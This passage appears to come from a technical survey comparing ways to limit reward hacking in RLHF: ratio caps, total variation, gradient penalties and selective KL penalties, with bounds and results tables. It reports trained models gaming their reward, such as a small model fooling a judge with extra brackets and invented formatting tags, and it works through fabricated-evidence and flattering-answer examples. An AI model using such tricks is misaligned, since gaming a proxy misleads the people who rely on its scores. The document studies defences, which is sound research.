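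Capping how many times more likely any output becomes can lose little proxy reward compared with limiting KL divergence. If the proxy has a standard normal distribution, sampling only from the top 1% makes those outputs 100 times as likely and averages 2.67, while no policy with the same KL divergence can average more than 3.03. Best-of-n sampling also makes no output more than n times as likely, but best-of-100 averages only 2.51.

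The larger loss is on tasks the reference seldom completes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the reference gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make any outcome, good or bad, at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference, so it would succeed at most once in 380 attempts. To succeed nearly always, it would need a q of about 1/38,000, which would also let any disaster become up to 38,000 times as common.

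Quantilization doesn't require estimating a divergence, even for long outputs. A program can draw N outputs from the reference and pick one at random from the best qN, and the guarantee still holds exactly. But with q = 0.01, it must generate at least a hundred outputs for each one it uses.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is at most δ and the error lies within a range of width M, the exploited error is at most Mδ. The earlier range bound used Pinsker's inequality to convert a KL budget into a limit on this distance, so a designer might consider capping the distance directly.

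Cohen and colleagues prove that capping this distance works badly. Any action that the best policy under the cap takes more often than the reference does must be optimal for the proxy, even if the reference perfectly imitates a trustworthy person. If the policy made some other action more likely than the reference does, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would raise the proxy reward. The move would not increase the distance, because the first action's contribution would fall by at least as much as the optimal action's rose. The original policy therefore could not have been the best one.

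The rarity of the optimal action makes no difference. With δ = 0.05, the policy in the fabricated-evidence example moves 5% of its probability from plain answers to fabricated ones. The true reward falls from 0.095 to −0.155, and the exploited error of 0.75 is the most the bound allows. Helpful answers, which the proxy correctly ranks above plain ones, become no more common. The policy could also move that 5% to an action the reference never takes, which a finite KL divergence would rule out.

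Total variation is easy to estimate from samples, because it is the average under the policy of 1 − 1/w, counting negative values as zero. It is not very informative for long texts, because it quickly approaches its maximum of 1. If many small changes add up to a KL divergence of 10 nats and the log ratio is roughly normal, total variation is already 0.97.

### Steering towards flat maxima

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the training gradient, which points in the direction of parameter change that raises the proxy reward fastest. The idea is that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to an answer changes its score a great deal. If the true reward varies smoothly, the proxy must be wrong near such a peak. Penalising steep gradients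 steers training towards flatter regions, where the proxy should be more accurate.

The paper proves a version of each step, but only for continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and text is discrete. The proof also shows that sharp peaks imply an inaccurate reward model, but not that flat regions imply an accurate one, so the method puts no upper limit on exploited error. For example, a reward model that gave similarly high scores to every flattering answer could create a broad, flat maximum in the wrong place.

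The penalty can be computed with little added time. The program calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again on the same samples, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one experiment, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The experiments compared the methods on Qwen 2.5 models. The chat figures measure how often GPT-4.1-Nano, which also supplied the training preferences, preferred a model's answers to reference answers. The mathematics figures measure accuracy on school problems.

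| | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Maths with model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
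| Maths with model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gap is widest where the proxy was easiest to exploit. Without a penalty, the small model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after. The gradient penalty did better in every comparison, although the results cover only small models from one family and the runs with the larger mathematics models were not repeated.

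The paper also examines resetting the reference. At the exact optimum, repeated resets are equivalent to using a smaller β. In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter summariser's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. The paper's explanation is that long training between resets also settles into flatter regions. If so, the result can depend as much on the path training takes as on the optimum of the objective.

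### Penalising only doubtful samples

*GARDO* keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about a tenth of an image generator's samples. Two auxiliary reward models also score each image. If the proxy ranks an image much higher within its batch than the auxiliary models do, the program treats the proxy's score as doubtful and applies the penalty to that image.

We can work out what this buys in the best case. Let 1_F equal one for flagged outputs and zero for the rest, and suppose that the flags catch every output the proxy overrates. The argument behind the central KL inequality then gives

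E_π[e] ≤ β E_π[1_F ln w] + 0.37β E₀[1_F exp(e/β)].

The policy can shift probability freely among outputs that the proxy scores correctly. If the flags mark exactly the fabricated answers and β = 5, the optimal policy is helpful 99.8% of the time and its true reward is 0.99, compared with 0.083 under an ordinary KL penalty at the same β. But if the auxiliary models also overrate fabricated evidence, nothing is flagged and the policy fabricates every time.

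The experiments trained an image generator to render legible text or to follow instructions about objects and their positions. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training, scored the quality of the images. None of the runs below divided rewards by their standard deviation, except possibly those that used *GARDO*'s full method.

 The runs without a KL penalty and those with a penalty on every sample are therefore directly comparable.

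| | Text score | HPSv3 | Composition score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every sample | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same with a bonus for diversity | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty allowed almost as much proxy gain as no penalty and preserved much more image quality. An ordinary KL penalty preserved the most quality on both tasks but slowed learning. Every selective run both selected samples and reset the reference, so the experiments do not separate the two effects. Two of the other quality measures in *GARDO* are the auxiliary models themselves, so they are not independent evidence.

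A program could compute the selective penalty for text as easily as the ordinary one, since both use the log ratio of each sample. The difficulty is finding auxiliary models that do not share the proxy's mistakes.

### The measures compared

In the table, σ is the error's standard deviation under the reference, except in the KL row, where it is the sub-Gaussian parameter. M is the width of the error's range.

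| Measure | Limit it gives | What it assumes | Estimation for long outputs | Room for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of K nats | Exploited error ≤ σ√(2K) | Light-tailed (sub-Gaussian) error | Easy: add up log ratios | Wide, but high-scoring errors grow exponentially |
| χ² on whole outputs | Exploited error ≤ σ√χ² | Finite variance | Hard: rare samples dominate | Ratios grow linearly with the proxy |
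| χ² on state visits | The same, for average reward per step | Finite variance over the reference's visits | Needs a well-trained discriminator | Good in some simulations, modest in others |
| Ratio cap of 1/q | Any nonnegative cost ≤ 1/q times its reference value | Finite average cost | No estimate needed, but at least 1/q samples per output | Rare successes grow at most 1/q times |
| Total variation of δ | Exploited error ≤ Mδ | Bounded error | Easy, but close to 1 for most long texts | Only proxy-optimal actions become more likely |
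| Gradient penalty | None | Exploits are sharp peaks and the true reward is smooth | Easy: one extra gradient per update | Wide: no charge for distance |
| KL on doubtful samples | A KL-type limit | Flags catch every overrated output, with a finite exponential moment | Easy, given independent auxiliary models | Wide wherever there are no flags |
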